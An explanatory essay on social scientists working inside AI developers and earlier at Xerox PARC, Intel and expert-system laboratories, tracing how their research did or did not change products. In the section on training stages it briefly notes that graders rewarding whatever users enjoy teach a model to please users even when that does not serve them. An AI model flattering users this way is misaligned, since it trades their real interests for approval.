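# What embedded social scientists can and cannot do inside AI developers

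## Who are the social scientists inside AI developers, and what are they hired to do?

An embedded social scientist is a researcher trained in a social science, such as anthropology, sociology or economics, who works as an employee or long-term resident at an organization that builds technology. The practice is older than today's AI industry. Xerox had anthropologists in its California laboratories from the 1970s. The companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now employ social scientists to study users, measure AI's effects on jobs and well-being, and advise on how a model should behave and what customers may do with it.

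Part of the case for working inside an AI developer is timing. In *Field Theory* (2026), Nelson, a sociologist and former acting head of the White House science office, warned that social scientists who wait until AI systems are entrenched can only document the consequences. Nelson was writing about scholars in general, most of whom will never work for an AI company. But a company job also gives social scientists access to data and computing power that academics covet, as Tiku reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026).

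### The disciplines and their methods

Anthropologists study how people live, work and make sense of their world, usually one setting at a time. Sociologists focus more on groups and institutions, and on who gains and who loses in them. Economists study how workers, firms and markets respond to incentives and new technology, mostly using numbers. The fields overlap. In an ethnography of the Los Angeles Police Department that Nelson surveys, for example, the sociologist Sarah Brayne found that predictive policing software expanded the surveillance of marginalized communities and shielded its users from accountability. The economist Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues analyzed millions of online job postings and found that employers who adopted AI advertised fewer jobs outside AI-intensive roles, though the effect on total employment was modest. Neither study could have replaced the other, because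 job postings don't show how an officer uses a risk score and fieldwork in one police department can't produce a national rate.

In ethnography, researchers spend a long time observing and talking with people in their own setting. Interviews are shorter and depend on what people can and will report about themselves, although a good interviewer can follow up an unexpected answer. A survey puts the same questions to many people, which shows how common something is if the researcher already knew what to ask. In an experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to different conditions and compares the results, which is the most direct way to establish a cause.

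Social scientists could use a survey, an experiment or an ethnography to study whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. A survey might show that heavy users report more loneliness, but not whether the chatbot made them lonely or lonely people sought it out. An experiment that randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot could separate the two explanations. An ethnographer who spent months with a dozen users might notice that some open the chatbot after a difficult call with a relative, a pattern that no questionnaire had covered. The ethnographer could not tell from so few people how many other users do the same.

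These methods are harder to tell apart inside AI companies, because the companies can collect words on a scale that no ethnographer could. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the web page of a team that studies how AI affects people, nearly 81,000 Claude users took part in a study of how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. The study collected an enormous amount of qualitative material, but the researchers did not observe the participants' lives, and people who avoid Claude were not included. In *Scaling social science research*, from February 2026, OpenAI's economists released GABRIEL, a toolkit that uses a language model to turn interviews, photographs and other qualitative material into numerical measurements. Researchers can use it to compare thousands of documents, but at least when they fix the categories in advance, the measurements may leave out the surprises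 an ethnographer looks for.

Philosophers are a different kind of hire, although press coverage often groups them with social scientists. They examine arguments, concepts and what people ought to do, and generally do not collect evidence about what people actually do. In *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026) reported for NPR that a growing number of AI labs were recruiting philosophers. *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), a list on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, includes four at Anthropic, with a fifth due to join in July, and five at Google DeepMind. Samuel Elgin wrote in a comment under the list that, as a consultant for AI firms, he gives a model a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its argument, and writes up how well it reasoned. A philosopher can use this method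 to show that a model's idea of respecting a user's choices is incoherent, but a social scientist would have to find out whether users feel respected.

### From written rules to a released model

Staff at AI companies shape a chatbot's answers indirectly, through a sequence of stages, rather than writing them line by line. A researcher's chance of changing the model depends a good deal on when in that sequence they contribute their research.

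The first stage is writing the behavior specification, a document that describes how the model should act, such as when it should refuse a request or how it should answer someone in distress. Some companies call it a "model spec" or a "constitution". The model behavior team is responsible for it. This team decides how a model should respond, then trains and tests it to do so. Philosophers are prominent in this work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described his new job as helping to design Claude's character and constitution.

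In the next stage, training, staff assemble example conversations and set up graders, either people or other AI models, to score the model's answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Much of what looks technical at this stage is a judgment about people. If graders give high marks to whatever users enjoy, the model learns to please users even when that doesn't serve them. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the page of the team that works on making models helpful, honest and harmless, its researchers build the training datasets and environments and develop the persona that Claude presents. Some specialists from other fields also take part. *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, an Anthropic advertisement from autumn 2026, offered experts $100,000 to $167,000 for four months' work that included designing tests and training environments in their own fields.

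Staff then test the model with fixed sets of questions and simulated situations. Responsible AI teams, whose job is to find and reduce harms such as bias in a company's AI products, do much of their work at this stage. A typical task is to check whether a system treats comparable people differently by sex or race. OpenAI has advertised for a data scientist to do this kind of work, though on the AI systems it uses to hire and promote its own employees. Researchers who study AI's effects on society may also write tests. In one advertisement for its Societal Impacts team, Anthropic sought a scientist to analyze patterns in real conversations with Claude and then build evaluations of whether Claude's responses were safe and in line with its constitution.

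Managers decide whether to release a model or feature by weighing the test results against a launch metric, a number such as user ratings in a trial. People in two kinds of job help inform this decision. User researchers study how people understand and use a product. *Product Policy*, an OpenAI advertisement for a data scientist, asked for someone to run such studies from first question to recommendation and to balance rigor with speed. Product policy staff write and apply the rules on what customers may do with the product, which are separate from the rules on what the model itself should say. The two jobs can overlap. OpenAI's *Quantitative UX Researcher, Product Policy* asked for a user researcher to define the numbers by which the company would judge its own policies. OpenAI also seeks outside advice, and its *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships* describes a post for someone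 who will bring independent experts into product and policy decisions.

Monitoring starts before release and continues after it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds monitoring during training and simulations of deployment. Staff can use what they learn from a released model in the next specification. Most societal impacts and economics research belongs to the monitoring stage, because it requires people who are already using the product.

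OpenAI's most explicit call for a social scientist covers the later part of the loop. The advertisement, *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement*, was still open in December 2026. It was for a senior researcher to study how AI affects well-being, learning, social connection, trust and human decision-making. The scientist would use records of how people use OpenAI's products, link them to surveys where appropriate, and run randomized experiments. They would also define each study's estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. The job suits an economist or a quantitative sociologist, and little of the work calls for the months an ethnographer might spend in somebody's home or workplace.

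So philosophers and engineers tend to work on writing the rules and training the model, while social scientists tend to study the model once it exists. There are exceptions, such as the Societal Impacts scientist who builds evaluations. But a finding made during monitoring changes a model only if someone takes it to the people who write the specification or set up the graders, and those people act on it.

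### The economists of 2026

Economists were the most conspicuous recruits of 2026. Google hired Alex Imas from the University of Chicago, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones from Stanford and Anton Korinek from the University of Virginia. All three are on leave from their universities, Tiku reported. She dated the hires to the months since May, but THE Journal's *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) had already listed Korinek in March among the founding hires of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank. UVA Darden (2025), the business school where he teaches, had announced the previous June that he would sit on a council of economists advising Anthropic on its research into AI and the labor market.

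The three will help produce research for decision-makers in government and business, according to Tiku. The Anthropic team that Korinek joined states on its page, *Economics*, that it aims to help policymakers and the public prepare for economic change. Korinek's own project is about how very powerful AI could reshape economic activity. He could do this job very well, and governments could act on his results, without any change in how Claude answers questions. By contrast, Anthropic hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, to connect its economics research to model training and development.

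Access to company data also doesn't settle the questions that people most want economists to answer. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, had pushed the company to share data on how people use ChatGPT. But she told Tiku that such data cannot show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent. The employer makes that decision, and the worker's chats may contain no sign of it.

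### How many are anthropologists or sociologists?

The public evidence does not allow even a rough estimate of how many social scientists work inside AI developers. Anthropic describes the staff of its Institute as machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists, but gives no figure for any of these groups. Nobody appears to have published a list of anthropologists and sociologists at AI companies like the one Daily Nous keeps for philosophers. Secrecy may be part of the reason. *AI and Business Anthropology* (Artz and Gamwell, 2026) introduces a collection of essays by anthropologists who work in or with business. According to one of those essays, much of the field's most adaptive practice is hidden behind client work and confidentiality agreements.

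A team's name is a poor guide to its members' training. Deep Ganguli, who started and leads Societal Impacts at Anthropic, has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and a degree in electrical engineering and computer science; he reads in the humanities and social sciences for fun. Saffron Huang, a researcher on the team, has a degree in applied mathematics and computer science with a minor in government, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's short biography, *Saffron Huang*. Both study society for a living, but neither has a degree in anthropology or sociology. In an earlier advertisement for the same team, Anthropic asked for experience with machine learning systems and treated previous work on societal impacts as welcome but not required. It also wanted people who could take direction and did not need to pursue their own research agenda, which is close to the opposite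 of how an academic ethnographer works.

Anthropic's autumn fellowship was open to people with doctorates in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, or with equivalent research experience, but Anthropic did not name anthropology or sociology. This suggests that the companies specifically seek economists and philosophers, and choose other social scientists mainly for their ability to handle large datasets. The evidence is weak, because one fellowship doesn't establish a hiring policy and an anthropologist may well hold a post with "user researcher" in the title.

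### Three levels of influence

Working inside a company doesn't necessarily give someone a say in what it does. A study by Melissa Vogel, one of the contributors whom Artz and Gamwell introduce, illustrates this. Vogel worked at a technology company that had committed itself to AI, and she led research into why few of its roughly 13,000 engineers were using an AI coding tool. Only the most junior engineers found the tool useful. More experienced engineers compared its output to an intern's and considered the tool a waste of time. Vogel then had to report this to senior leaders who expected good news.

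The lowest level of influence is being heard, which means that people with authority receive a finding and take it in. Vogel was aiming for this level when she tried to report to senior leadership, and Artz and Gamwell mention no decision that she altered. The middle level is changing something that is built. Vogel would have reached it if her study had led the company's developers to rework the tool so that experienced engineers could use it. At an AI developer, this might mean changing a line in the behavior specification or a grader's instructions, or adding a new test. The highest level is stopping or redirecting a decision. In Vogel's case, the leaders would have dropped the tool or postponed its adoption.

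Counting the first level, being heard, as the second or third would make almost every embedded researcher look influential, because managers can easily attend a presentation, thank the researcher and go ahead as planned. OpenAI promises in its advertisement that the applied scientist's work will "inform" product and policy decisions, and a company can keep that promise by reading a report. The company may also benefit from the researcher's presence whatever it does with the research. Tiku observes that firms which hire academics gain expertise that keeps some of the authority of an outside expert, and they gain it as soon as they announce the appointment.

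Influence is also hard to prove because a researcher may recommend what managers had already decided to do. Showing the middle level requires a specific thing that changed and some reason to think the research caused the change. Showing the highest level requires a decision that changed direction after the researcher spoke. Anthropic says it turns its Societal Impacts findings into changes to Claude's behavior, new evaluations and product improvements. This is an employer's claim to the middle level, and it is credible only to the extent that individual changes can be traced to the research.

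## What did anthropologists change at Xerox and Intel?

Xerox, the photocopier company, founded the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970, when it was worried about its place in the office of the future. PARC helped develop the personal computer and was among the first corporate laboratories to hire anthropologists. One of them, Lucy Suchman, stayed for twenty years and wrote candidly about how hard it was to change the company. Her account is the fullest available, but she is judging her own career, and colleagues who stayed on at Xerox give a more positive account.

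### Students in the branch offices

Jeff Rulifson, a computer scientist who managed PARC's Office Research Group, invited the first anthropologist. He thought poorly of the models of office work that consulting firms were offering Xerox. According to Suchman's *Consuming Anthropology*, Rulifson had been reading the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss when he knocked on doors at the University of California, Berkeley, and met Eleanor Wynn, a graduate student in linguistic anthropology. Wynn worked at PARC in the summer of 1976. The following summer, Rulifson placed three graduate students in Xerox's branch sales offices for six weeks. *Work Practice Analysis at Xerox*, by two insiders, Szymanski and Whalen, gives a different account, in which he hired six Berkeley students at once in 1976.

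Offices had had trouble with word processors, and Rulifson suspected that the machines were mostly sound but that their designers had thought only about one person at one keyboard. A new machine might disrupt the way people in an office worked together, and little was known about how they did that. The branch office under study was due to test a prototype information system the next summer, so the students were there early enough for their findings to matter.

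The project met objections from branch managers and computer scientists. Suchman draws on a 1979 account by Carole Browner and Michael Chibnik, who worked on the project. Branch managers were under pressure to keep productivity up and did not want researchers getting in the way. They also feared that the researchers would report practices that departed from official procedure. Senior managers responded by agreeing to the study themselves and then advising the branches to cooperate, so branch managers could refuse only in theory. Computer scientists at PARC who were already studying the flow of paper in the same office were uneasy about how the two projects would fit together.

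The students' report stressed how many decisions clerks have to make on their own, and how much an office depends on good relations between groups such as customer service staff and sales representatives. Rulifson mainly wanted to show that "this crazy project" could be done at all, and he boasted that Xerox's chief competitor had only an industrial psychologist. He succeeded in showing that, but Suchman mentions no resulting change to the prototype, so the project reached only the lowest level on the scale of influence, being heard.

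### The accounting office

Suchman arrived in 1978 as Wynn's research assistant and became an intern in Rulifson's group a year later. She had planned to write her dissertation on everyday life in a large corporation, but the computer scientists around her distracted her. They were building office systems by modeling office procedures, and they assumed that procedural work was ready for automation because computers also run on procedures. Suchman doubted this, so she looked for the most routine office work she could find and chose PARC's own accounting office.

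Suchman sat with the staff while they processed expense reports and bills. In *I have, more than ever, a sense of the immovability of these institutions* (2000), an interview recorded the previous year, she explained that their instructions described what the finished file should look like, not how to process an expense report. Auditors might pull out any folder, so the clerks worked toward a file that an informed reader could take as a record of procedure being followed. If a trip was unusual, the supervisor would help the traveler find a way to claim for it within the policy. Suchman argued that the clerks had to improvise in order to follow the rules at all, whereas people are usually pictured as following the rules most of the time and occasionally departing from them.

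In *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, Suchman (1983) told system designers that they recognized how central procedures were to an office but tended to ignore the work of carrying them out. This delighted researchers in office automation who had begun to argue for programs that represented workers' knowledge instead of fixed procedures, because an anthropologist had now given them evidence that even clerks relied on knowledge. Her own conclusion suited them less. She thought every job, including a lawyer's, combined tedious work that a machine could usefully do with judgment that should be left to people, and that designers should therefore automate only small pieces.

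People in the field used the accounting study to support a direction they already favored, so their use of it is weak evidence that the research changed anything they built.

### The copier and its electronic coach

In October 1979 Xerox began producing the 8200, a one-ton copier that could make 70 copies a minute, print on both sides and staple. Engineers had a year to develop it as a stopgap against a rival Kodak machine, according to Xerox Nostalgia's *Xerox 8200* (2013), a page where former technicians share memories. Customers complained that the copier was too complicated, and Xerox staff in Rochester, New York, brought the problem to PARC.

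Suchman's colleagues there decided to replace the printed instructions with an expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as facts and rules. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the revised edition of Suchman's book on the project, describes a computer attached to the copier to teach people how to use it. The designers imagined an intelligent coach standing next to the user. Suchman wrote her dissertation about their project. The team connected the system to an 8200 copier at PARC, and she studied what went wrong when her own colleagues and less technical users tried it. In a video that became famous in the field, two eminent computer scientists try and fail to understand the copier's instructions.

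The designers had built the system on the planning model, which was then AI's standard account of how people act. For the copier it amounted to this:

1. A person has a goal, works out a plan for reaching it, and carries out the plan.
2. To understand what a person is doing, an observer infers the plan.
3. A program that has the right plan can therefore treat what the person does as steps in it, and give the next instruction at the right moment.

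If somebody wanted two-sided copies of a hundred-page paper, the program would call up the plan for that job and try to follow the user through it. It had very little information about what the user was doing. Code that Xerox PARC staff wrote for the 8200 copier between 1982 and 1984 collects a 30-byte status report from the machine, which covers the buttons the user has selected, the warning lights, the covers and doors, paper jams, and whether there is a document in the automatic feeder. A programmer noted in a comment that the copier cannot detect a user opening the top paper tray. In the code's simulator, laying an original on the glass does not change the status report. The file does not mention Suchman's study, but the laboratory, the machine and the years are the same.

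Suppose the program tells a user to put a page on the glass and press the start button, and the user lays the page face up. The copier registers the button press, which matches the plan, so the program goes on to the next step even though the copy is blank. Or suppose the user correctly opens the top tray, as instructed, and waits. The copier hasn't detected this, so the same instruction stays on the screen, and the user may well conclude that they opened the wrong tray. A human coach would have avoided both problems by watching the user.

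Better sensors would clearly help with this, but in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the Xerox report of her research, Suchman traced the trouble to the project of "substituting plans for actions". A plan, she said, does not take anyone from one point to another any more than the accounting manual produced a finished expense report. People make plans and refer to them along the way, but they have to work out what the plan means for the circumstances in front of them. She drew on ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies the methods by which people make sense of ordinary situations. Its researchers had shown that speakers adjust even a single sentence while saying it, according to how the listener is taking it. Two people reach an understanding by this continual adjustment, without either having to infer a finished plan in the other's head.

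The copier study supports these two separate claims unequally. It provides strong evidence that a program with a fixed plan and hardly any view of the user will lose track of what the user is doing. But nobody tested a planning program with a much better view, so the study cannot show how one would have done. For that part of the case, Suchman relied on the accounting office and on earlier studies of conversation.

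### Who in AI took it up?

Philip Agre and David Chapman, of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were already making technical objections to the planning model. Suchman recalled that they loved her research because it supported theirs from a completely different direction. She was just as pleased to find them, because they could criticize the model as insiders and she couldn't. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) contrasted the view of a plan as a program to execute with the view of a plan as something closer to spoken directions, which the person following them has to interpret. Suchman had said something very similar about the accounting manual.

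The book based on Suchman's dissertation came out in 1987, and Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, called it a landmark among principled challenges to the assumptions of AI and cognitive science. But when an interviewer suggested in 1999 that she had destroyed the illusion, Suchman answered, "No, I'm afraid the illusion was more robust." She thought she had thrown "a little monkey wrench into the works", so that people in AI had to stop and consider alternatives. She also attributed much of her impact to arguments AI researchers were already having among themselves.

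Suchman's research gave critics inside AI a better case, and it reached far more people than a report to Xerox managers would have. But Agre and Chapman had begun their work without her, so it doesn't count as something she changed.

### The green button

Suchman did not inspire Xerox's big green start button, though this is the influence for which she is best known in business. According to the popular story, she filmed office workers struggling with a copier, and Xerox invented the button after its engineers saw the video. In 2005 Spencer Ante, a reporter at *Business Week*, asked her whether this was true. She told him that the 8200 already had the button, and that Xerox had advertised the machine on television as so easy to use that pressing the button was all anyone needed to know. She had questioned that claim in her research. *Anthropology as ‘Brand’* (Suchman 2007) reproduces the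 exchange. PARC later corrected the story too, in UX Magazine's *Busting the Myth of the Giant Green Button*.

Suchman's proposal was harder to put in an advertisement. The copier's interface could be improved, but however good it became, people would still have to work out how to use an unfamiliar machine, and the green button hid that work. She argued that selling equipment as needing no time to learn is a false economy, and that front-line workers usually bear the consequences. Xerox could have changed how it marketed copiers or told customers to set aside time for training, but Suchman doesn't report that it did either. Ante then asked for one clear example of a product that her work had improved, and her paper gives none.

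The paper also misdates the release of the 8200 copier. In her reply to Ante, Suchman put it in the late 1980s, but she had submitted her dissertation in 1984 and Xerox issued the report in February 1985. She probably meant the late 1970s, since the copier went into production in 1979, if Xerox Nostalgia is right.

Ante's question was part of a pattern that Suchman had grown tired of. *The New York Times* and *Business Week* both ran stories in 1991 about the novelty of anthropologists in companies, and other publications kept presenting them as new for the next fifteen years. These stories tended to leave out details. For instance, a 1998 story in MIT Technology Review traced PARC's anthropologists back to Suchman's arrival in 1979, omitting Wynn and the students in the branch offices.

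Suchman's explanation is that anthropology had become a kind of brand. Companies in the 1990s were spending heavily on images that set them apart from competitors, and employing an anthropologist suggested that a company understood its customers in some deep and slightly exotic way. The researchers felt this inside PARC too, where computer scientists would call out "Here come the anthropologists!" when several of them walked down the hall together. Suchman added that an anthropologist working between a product's developers and its customers connects the two, but also helps to keep their contact limited and manageable. Developers who work with an ethnographer might feel less need to meet customers themselves.

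Suchman's evidence is mostly magazine headlines and her own experience, which can't establish why Xerox's managers kept the group on. It does show that the publicity was separate from the influence. The press credited her with a button she had criticized, and she could not point to any product that her criticism had changed.

### Caltrans, and the managers who disappeared

After the copier, Suchman wanted to study technology where people used it. With a large grant from the furniture maker Steelcase, she and a team spent about three years watching ground operations at San Jose airport. Then in 1989 she formed the Work Practice and Technology group at PARC, which had four anthropologists and two computer scientists.

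Having programmers on the team "made a tremendous difference", Suchman said. Engineers can easily agree with general recommendations and then forget them. Building a working system means settling every detail, and she found that this forced the anthropologists to deal with questions they could otherwise have avoided. They could also show the system to other technologists. They modeled their approach on a movement in Scandinavia, where academic computer scientists worked with trade unions to design systems with the workers who would use them. The Scandinavians cared about democracy at work, but Suchman admits that when the PARC group presented the method to Xerox, they played down the politics and promised better designs.

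Their most ambitious project began in 1995 with the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans). A team of civil engineers in Oakland was building a bridge, and the team's letters, memos, permits and reports filled rows of three-ring binders. The PARC researchers shadowed the engineers, sat in on their meetings, and worked out with them how to scan, label and search the papers. Randall Trigg, a computer scientist, wrote most of the code and combined it with commercial software. By August 1999 about 2,000 documents were online, and an intern came in several days a week to add more.

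Neither side paid the other. Caltrans contributed its engineers' time, and the researchers contributed their own, along with a scanner and a computer that they persuaded Xerox to donate. This arrangement left the researchers free to explore, since they hadn't contracted to deliver a finished product, and the engineers would come away better able to judge future vendors' promises. But it also puzzled people at Xerox. Some managers thought a customer as large as Caltrans should pay, and nobody was sure who owned the software.

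Caltrans is a clear case of the middle level of influence. The engineers got a system that would not have existed without the research, and its design came from watching them work. But the group also wanted to change Xerox, whose scanners and copiers the prototype was supposed to show off. The group held regular workshops in Rochester for the office products division. The product people would get tremendously excited and say that everyone must work together, "and then they disappear".

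Suchman did not think they had been insincere. They went back to urgent deadlines, or a reorganization gave them a different job, and the researchers had to start again with somebody new. The development process was designed to keep customers from interrupting the developers. PARC also gave researchers little reward for the dull work of making a prototype usable, and the next project was always more attractive. Suchman rejected the common complaint that ethnography is too slow for product development. Her group was usually waiting for Xerox products that were late or canceled, and had to build its prototypes without them.

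So the Caltrans work at Xerox got no further than being heard. Suchman doesn't describe any product that the company changed because of the work, or any that it stopped or postponed, which would have been the highest level. Her explanation fits what she saw, but so does the simpler one that the product managers liked the prototype and didn't think enough customers would buy it, and she doesn't report asking them.

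### The group disbands

By the mid-1990s, the anthropologists' part of PARC was now called the Knowledge and Practices Laboratory, and "practice", their word for what people really do at work, had become official vocabulary. They appeared to have won the argument, but Suchman found that she had less room to disagree than before. She could negotiate with the computer scientists while they disagreed with her openly. Once everyone was supposed to share one program, interpreting "practice" differently looked like disloyalty.

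Growing attention to Xerox's share price made this worse. Researchers had taken little interest in it when Suchman arrived, but by the end of her time there it came up at every laboratory meeting. Anyone who critically discussed the economics behind it risked seeming naive, or ungrateful to the company that paid them. Managers also wanted researchers to assess the market for their own ideas. Suchman felt unqualified to do this and didn't want to give up her own commitments, and someone told her she was resistant to change.

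The Work Practice and Technology group disbanded in 2000. Suchman (2011) writes in *Work practice and technology* that the group's members marked the occasion with a symposium on the next twenty years of research, which drew more than a hundred people from North America, Europe, Japan and Australia. In *Consuming Anthropology* she describes how debate was closed down, but she doesn't say that this led to the end of the group. Xerox was also cutting costs in these years, and it turned PARC into a subsidiary soon afterwards. So the disbanding isn't a documented case of sidelining, although the loss of room for criticism that she describes is a milder form of it.

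Szymanski and Whalen describe these years as a period of growth. Social scientists continued to work at three Xerox research centers, in California, New York State and France. Business units asked for their help with clients, and the researchers trained Xerox's consultants to do simple studies of work themselves. The studies also became much more closely tied to design. The two accounts can be reconciled. Xerox kept the methods and found more uses for them, but researchers, at least at PARC, had less freedom to ask whether those uses were good.

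### Repair technicians and Eureka

The strongest claim that social research changed something at Xerox concerns the copier repair technicians. Julian Orr, a founding member of Suchman's group, studied them at work. According to Works in Progress, he found that they worked in regional teams, cared a great deal about the machines and the customers, and gave little thought to the corporation. Misuse caused about half the faults they saw, such as the wrong brand of toner or paper loaded with the curl facing the wrong way, so they had a saying: "Don't fix the machine, fix the customer." Much of what they knew was not in any manual, and they passed it on by telling one another stories about difficult repairs.

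Xerox later introduced Eureka, a system that let technicians write up their own repair tips and share them with colleagues elsewhere. Szymanski and Whalen credit another PARC researcher, Olivier Raiman, with discovering the informal sharing that inspired it, although people often describe Eureka as Orr's research turned into software. Orr may have helped make Eureka possible, since he worked in the same building as Raiman and studied the same technicians, but that is harder to show.

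The case for the middle level doesn't depend on Orr alone. The sociologists Marilyn Whalen and Jack Whalen came to PARC about ten years after Suchman founded her group, and their studies contributed to Eureka. General Motors and Telecom Italia later took part in projects modeled on it. Jack Whalen co-wrote the account that describes Eureka as a success, so he is not a neutral judge, but the other companies' interest is some independent support. Eureka's admirers usually point to the money it saved Xerox on repairs. Savings would show that sharing tips worked, but not how much of the idea came from social scientists. Szymanski and Whalen don't give a figure for the savings in their history.

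Eureka also had an advantage over the critique of the green button because it helped technicians do a job that Xerox already wanted done and did not require anyone to withdraw a claim or delay a launch.

### Intel

Intel also employed anthropologists, including John Sherry and Genevieve Bell, who became one of the best-known social scientists in the industry. Szymanski and Whalen list Intel with IBM, Microsoft and Yahoo as companies that took up the kind of research Xerox had pioneered, sometimes by hiring people trained there. They write that all four companies produced important results in research and development.

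The evidence for Intel is much thinner than for Xerox. Szymanski and Whalen name no Intel chip or computer that an anthropologist changed. Their example is a book that Bell was then writing with the computer scientist Paul Dourish. A book can influence a whole field, as Suchman's did, but it doesn't show what Intel's engineers did with the research. Bell's prominence doesn't show this either, because Suchman was also prominent, and the press admired her for the wrong thing. The evidence indicates that Intel's anthropologists were heard, but it doesn't support a higher grade of influence.

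## What happens when a social scientist is placed in a technical laboratory?

Suchman's group at Xerox largely chose its own projects, but three later placements had more definite designs. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist, spent about ten years in laboratories that built expert systems and medical software, first as an observer and then as a member of a design team. Erik Fisher, a scholar of science policy, ran a program that sent researchers into science laboratories for about twelve weeks at a time with a fixed set of questions to ask. Paul Rabinow, another anthropologist, helped lead one of four divisions at a national center for synthetic biology, the engineering of living cells, until he lost the post.

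### What expert-system builders counted as work

The laboratories Forsythe entered in the 1980s were building programs much like the electronic coach on the Xerox copier, though often for doctors. MYCIN, one of the best known, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. A "knowledge engineer", usually a graduate student, built such a program by asking a specialist how they reached their decisions and turning the answers into rules. Many of the programs performed very well technically, but their intended users resisted them.

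Forsythe studied the engineers as an anthropologist might study any other community. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she reported that they counted writing programs and thinking about problems as "work", but mostly not the meetings, correspondence and fundraising that filled much of their day. They viewed the specialists' work just as selectively. A doctor asked how she diagnoses an infection, for example, will probably describe symptoms and test results. She may not mention that she first asked the night nurse how the patient had seemed, because she doesn't think of that as part of diagnosing. An engineer who only interviews her won't find out, so the program will have no rule for it.

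The engineers had an equally narrow idea of knowledge. Forsythe's article *Engineering Knowledge*, from the same year, describes how they treated it as something in one expert's head that they could extract and put into a machine. Anthropologists also look for knowledge in habits and in relations between people, and an expert may be unable to put that knowledge into words.

Forsythe connected this to a fault that builders called "falling off the knowledge cliff." An expert system could do well on the cases its rules covered, then fail abruptly on a case slightly outside them. Forsythe argued that the builders, who considered the problem purely technical, had partly caused it by collecting an incomplete account of what experts do.

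Her years of observation are good evidence of how the builders thought and talked, but weaker evidence of why the programs failed, because she had no systems built from observation to compare with the ones built from interviews. Even after excellent fieldwork, a rule-based program would probably fail on unusual cases, since somebody still has to foresee each case and write a rule for it.

James Fleck, who had studied the history of AI, challenged Forsythe's portrait of the engineers in *Knowing Engineers?*, and she wrote a reply. AcaWiki's *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a reader's summary of her collected essays, describes her in this exchange as "an unabashedly critical scholar". The summary also notes that her position was exposed. Anthropologists had traditionally held more power than the people they studied, but in a laboratory they had less and depended on their subjects as colleagues.

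### The migraine program

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist who had helped create MYCIN, worked with Forsythe on a program that was supposed to avoid these mistakes. Their team at the University of Pittsburgh also included a neurologist and a psychologist, and the National Library of Medicine funded the work. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995) describes the first phase. Forsythe was the third author, so this is partly her own account.

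The program was for people with migraine. Before seeing the doctor, a patient answered an average of about 50 questions on a computer, and the doctor received a printed summary. After the visit, the doctor or a nurse entered the diagnosis and the prescription. The program then produced an information sheet for that patient, who could click on highlighted words to open a menu of further questions.

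The fieldworkers spent 70 hours watching consultations at seven neurology sites around Pittsburgh. They observed 78 patients, 29 of whom had headaches, and recorded 36 of the visits. They also interviewed twelve migraine sufferers away from the clinic, for about an hour each, to find out what people were not telling their doctors.

Two of the team's starting assumptions were wrong, even though neurologists had confirmed both. The first was that patients mainly wanted textbook information about the physiology of migraine and the drugs for it. Many were more worried that they had a brain tumor or had suffered a stroke, and they tended not to tell the doctor. Some feared during a severe attack that it would kill them, even though they knew they had survived every previous one. So the team added reassurance about tumors and strokes to the information for every user, whether or not they had asked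 for it.

The second assumption, that patients knew little about their condition, had led the team to plan a conventional tutoring program. In fact patients knew a great deal about their own attacks, while the neurologists' knowledge was general and formal. The team gave up the tutoring program and tried instead to help patients apply medical information to their own lives. The fieldworkers also compiled 166 questions that migraine sufferers had expressed, and the team drew on these for the menus.

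The fieldwork therefore reached the middle level of influence. Buchanan and colleagues identify the assumption, the observation that overturned it and the resulting design change, which Suchman could not do for any Xerox product.

It is harder to say whether the changes made the program better. Sixteen people with headaches tried it, and only three of them saw a neurologist as part of the trial. All sixteen liked it, and twelve said they had learned something they would not have asked their doctor about. One said the information had changed her life. But only nine thought it would help them manage their headaches, and eight found something in it confusing or inappropriate. An interviewer sat beside each person throughout, which may have encouraged polite answers. The team acknowledged that it did not measure anyone's health. Nobody tried a version designed without the fieldwork.

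The main complaint was that the program lacked information about the particular drugs people were taking. The team had expected this because the program's store of medical facts was unfinished. The complaint is still slightly at odds with the fieldwork, in which "how does my migraine drug work?" was at the bottom of patients' concerns. But people may have wanted to know about side effects rather than how the drug worked.

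### The assumptions that survived

Forsythe later criticized the program herself in her essay *New Bottles, Old Wine*, arguing that it still contained the assumptions of the people who had built it. Before the fieldwork began, the team had decided that patients lacked information and that a computer could supply it. The program largely supplied what neurologists considered information. She feared that a program meant to give patients more power might strengthen the doctor's position instead.

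Her argument is supported by the sheet that the program generated for one patient, a 36-year-old woman the team called Camphor, whose visit to a neurologist the fieldworkers had observed. In the team's own ranking of what patients want to know, whether something is seriously wrong comes first and what a migraine is comes last. Yet the sheet begins with the diagnosis and a general description of migraine, and mentions tumors and strokes only in the second paragraph. That paragraph reads, "Do not worry. You were diagnosed as suffering from migraine," and then mentions her normal physical examination. Buchanan and colleagues explain that the opening paragraph, too, was meant to assure the patient that the diagnosis was correct.

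But elsewhere in the paper they write that migraine is hard to diagnose, that no laboratory test distinguishes it from several other kinds of headache, and that many doctors lack the time to take a proper history. A patient might reasonably want to know how sure the doctor was. The program could not show this uncertainty because it treated whatever diagnosis the clinic entered as settled.

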